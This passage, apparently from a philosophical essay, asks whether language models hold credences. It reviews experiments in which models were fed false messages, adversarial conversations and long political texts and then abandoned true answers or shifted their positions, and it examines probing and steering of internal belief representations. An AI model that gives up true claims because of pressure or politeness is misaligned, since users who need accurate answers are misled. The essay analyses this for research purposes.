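| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 57.9 | 28.8 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 60.7 | 17.2 | 19.6 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 45.3 | 12.7 | 7.2 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 8.9 | 4.7 | 45.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 4.3 | 1.5 | 4.7 |

The messages were false, but a model cannot know that for certain, and a confident account of a supposed medical trial would shift many people's confidence. A model with a credence of 0.95 in its answer has odds of 19 to 1. Suppose each message counts as a report from a source like the one in the earlier lake example, which is four times as likely to say something if it is true as if it is false. One such report against the answer reduces the odds to 4.75 to 1, and a second reduces them to about 1.2 to 1, a credence of 0.54. It would take three independent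 reports to bring the credence below one half.

The smallest Llama model made 82.5% of its reversals after the first message. Either its credence was much lower than 0.95 to begin with, or it gave the message more weight than a source of that quality deserves. Huang and colleagues chose questions on which GPT-4o was at least 95% confident, but the small model may have been much less sure. Reversals are also a coarse measure, because a fall from 0.55 to 0.45 counts as one but a fall from 0.99 to 0.55 doesn't.

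Some of the comparisons are more informative because the evidence stays roughly the same while something else changes. Rewriting the messages in a politer tone raised the small Llama model's score on general facts from 4.3 to 23.5. A system prompt that gave GPT-4o-mini low self-esteem lowered its score on the same questions from 84.0 to 64.5. Neither politeness nor self-esteem bears on the facts, although the polite rewriting may also have removed some of the argument. Asking models to state their confidence also made them give way sooner. This resembles the interference problem for bets, because measuring confidence appears to change how it behaves.

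After further training on examples in which it had been misled, GPT-4o-mini resisted 98.6% of persuasion attempts. A model that had simply learned to repeat its first answer would score just as well. Someone with credences should resist weak evidence but yield to strong evidence, so we would want to know how the retrained model responds to true corrections before interpreting this result as firmer belief.

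In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) examine whether models have core beliefs, the basic commitments that support the rest of a person's picture of the world and that people rarely abandon. They put models through branching adversarial conversations on science, history, geography, biology and mathematics. Most models failed to keep a stable worldview, and some recent ones held out longer but eventually gave up key commitments. These failures are harder to excuse as responses to testimony. The evidence for a basic fact of geography is so strong that a stranger's insistence should barely change a model's confidence in it, and conversational pressure in mathematics is not evidence unless it contains a valid argument. The result counts against attributing highly resilient credences in such claims to the models. It is weaker evidence against attributing credences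 at all, because a credence need not be resilient. A model that abandons a claim under pressure may also have changed only what it is willing to say, not how likely it takes the claim to be.

### Arguments and long reading

The right response is even harder to determine for moral and political questions. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their positions, had them debate, read or do research, and asked again. After ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and requests that raised safety concerns, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.9%. When another model used factual information to persuade them, the rates were 72.7% for GPT-5 and 27.2% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Many of these positions are not credences in factual claims, and some concern whether to help with a request.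 A good argument about a moral dilemma is also a reason to reconsider.

In the reading task, which had no persuader, models read political texts of up to 80,000 words and then answered survey questions on subjects such as gun control. Grok 4 changed its position in 27.2% of cases and GPT-5 in 13.5%. When the models did their own research, which left shorter excerpts in the conversation, GPT-5's rate fell to 1.7%. These rates include any changes that would have occurred if the researchers had simply asked the same questions twice, and such changes may account for nearly all of the 1.7%.

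Geng and colleagues tested whether the information in the texts caused the changes in position. For each survey question, they masked the sentences closest to it in meaning. Grok 4 changed its position in 90% of cases after reading a selection of conservative texts unmasked, in 86.7% with the 10 closest sentences masked, and in 90% with 200 masked. The researchers conclude that the overall framing of the texts matters more than specific information about the topic.

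If so, much of the change would not be a response to evidence. But in the other manipulation, Grok 4 read only the 50 closest sentences and again changed its position in 90% of cases. Either the relevant sentences or the rest of the text alone was enough to change its position. With three texts and ten survey questions, each figure rests on about 30 cases, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. A long political book also makes its case in many places, and a sentence can be close in meaning without being relevant as evidence, as the researchers acknowledge. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the shift was justified.

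The models' actions changed as well as their statements, though not always to the same extent. The researchers gave models tasks in which choosing a tool or an action implied a position. After debate, GPT-5's choices shifted in 40.6% of cases and its statements in 54.7%. After research, its choices shifted in 9.9% of cases and its statements in 1.7%. Stated positions mostly changed in the first few rounds of persuasion, while choices kept changing as the conversation grew longer. The added text evidently affected more than the models' willingness to agree with whoever was talking to them.

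A cleaner test would control the strength of the evidence. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad likewise say that researchers will have to vary the relevance and reliability of added information to tell unwarranted fragility from a proper response. For the lake, researchers could add either a survey report of known reliability or an unrelated passage of equal length. A credence of 0.75 should rise to 0.92 with the report from the earlier example and stay at 0.75 with the unrelated passage. If the readings rose about equally in both cases, the model would be reacting to the presence of added text rather than its content. The test is still possible when the spread is large, but it takes more readings. With a spread of 0.15, seven independent readings before the report and seven after are just enough for an average rise of 0.17 to exceed two standard errors.

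### Looking for beliefs inside the network

A model's beliefs may be steadier than its answers, even if those answers change under pressure. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues for interpreting a system's mechanisms and behaviour in terms of attitudes to propositions, including belief and subjective probability. To do this, researchers need to know what would make an internal state a belief.

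*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for belief representations, each of which a state can meet by degrees. Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the network because they doubt that behaviour alone will reveal stable beliefs in a language model, which can't collect winnings from a bet and may not care about money. Researchers can, however, read and alter every number in the network.

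Accuracy requires the state to match the truth on questions we expect the model to know the answer to, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why models perform well. Accuracy isn't sufficient, because on the plain facts that researchers can use for testing, truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online, and a probe may be detecting one of those instead.

**Coherence** requires the readings to be consistent across negations and other logical combinations, and to stay the same when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same number. This criterion applies directly to irrelevant prompt changes. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein found that a probe can fail it badly. They tested the probe that Xia and colleagues call SAPLMA, whose readings also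 varied most across instructions. Its accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when the set included negated sentences, even after some training on negations.

**Uniformity** requires the same decoding method to work on different subjects, so that a probe trained on cities can also decode beliefs about plants. Herrmann and Levinstein present this as partly a practical demand that could become easier to meet as methods improve.

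**Use** requires the model to draw on the state to produce its output. Researchers can test this by altering the state. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If researchers shift its internal representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and the model then recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably using that representation.

Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence criterion sets no numerical limit on how much a reading may change under rewording. They say that people aren't perfectly coherent either, and that models need only be coherent enough for the notion of belief to be useful. Citing Leitgeb's theory, they also suggest that new information in a conversation should not generally cause a model to drop certain beliefs. They do not make this a fifth criterion because philosophers disagree about requirements on how beliefs change over time, and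 the methods for testing them are immature.

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied the four criteria to a range of models. Large models did well on accuracy. Steering their activations along the directions identified by the probes reliably changed their behaviour, which is evidence of use. Probes trained on varied data also found directions that worked across subjects. Coherence was only moderate. There is therefore stronger evidence that models contain states that are sensitive to truth and affect behaviour than that these states are consistent across statements with the same meaning. That may be enough to attribute outright belief, since a state can stay on the same side of a boundary while its exact value shifts. It gives weaker support for reading a precise credence, such as 0.75, off a probe.

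Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that methods of this kind are "too fragile" for what researchers need, and that interpretation should start from behaviour. Their proposal is in the spirit of interpretationist accounts of belief. The probe results lend it some support. Stability scores changed with the choice of estimator, one of the three probes gave weaker results, and a probe that had looked accurate failed when statements were negated. A measurement that changes with the method used can't by itself establish the model's credence.

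The objection is less damaging to Herrmann and Levinstein than to someone who would trust an accurate probe on its own, because the use criterion already ties internal states to behaviour. But the same models gave up true statements after reading invented ones and changed their answers when a message became more polite, so credences based on answers alone would be just as unstable as the answers.

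Running probes while the added text is still in the prompt would help decide between the two approaches. Suppose a model has read a hundred sentences about invented cities and now denies that Surat is in India. If the probe's reading for Surat has also fallen, the internal state is no steadier than the answer. If the reading is still high, and raising or lowering it still changes what the model does in other tasks, then arguably the credence survived and only the answer changed. If the reading is high but altering it doesn't affect the model's behavior, it fails the use criterion, and Friedman and Duede would be right to disregard it.
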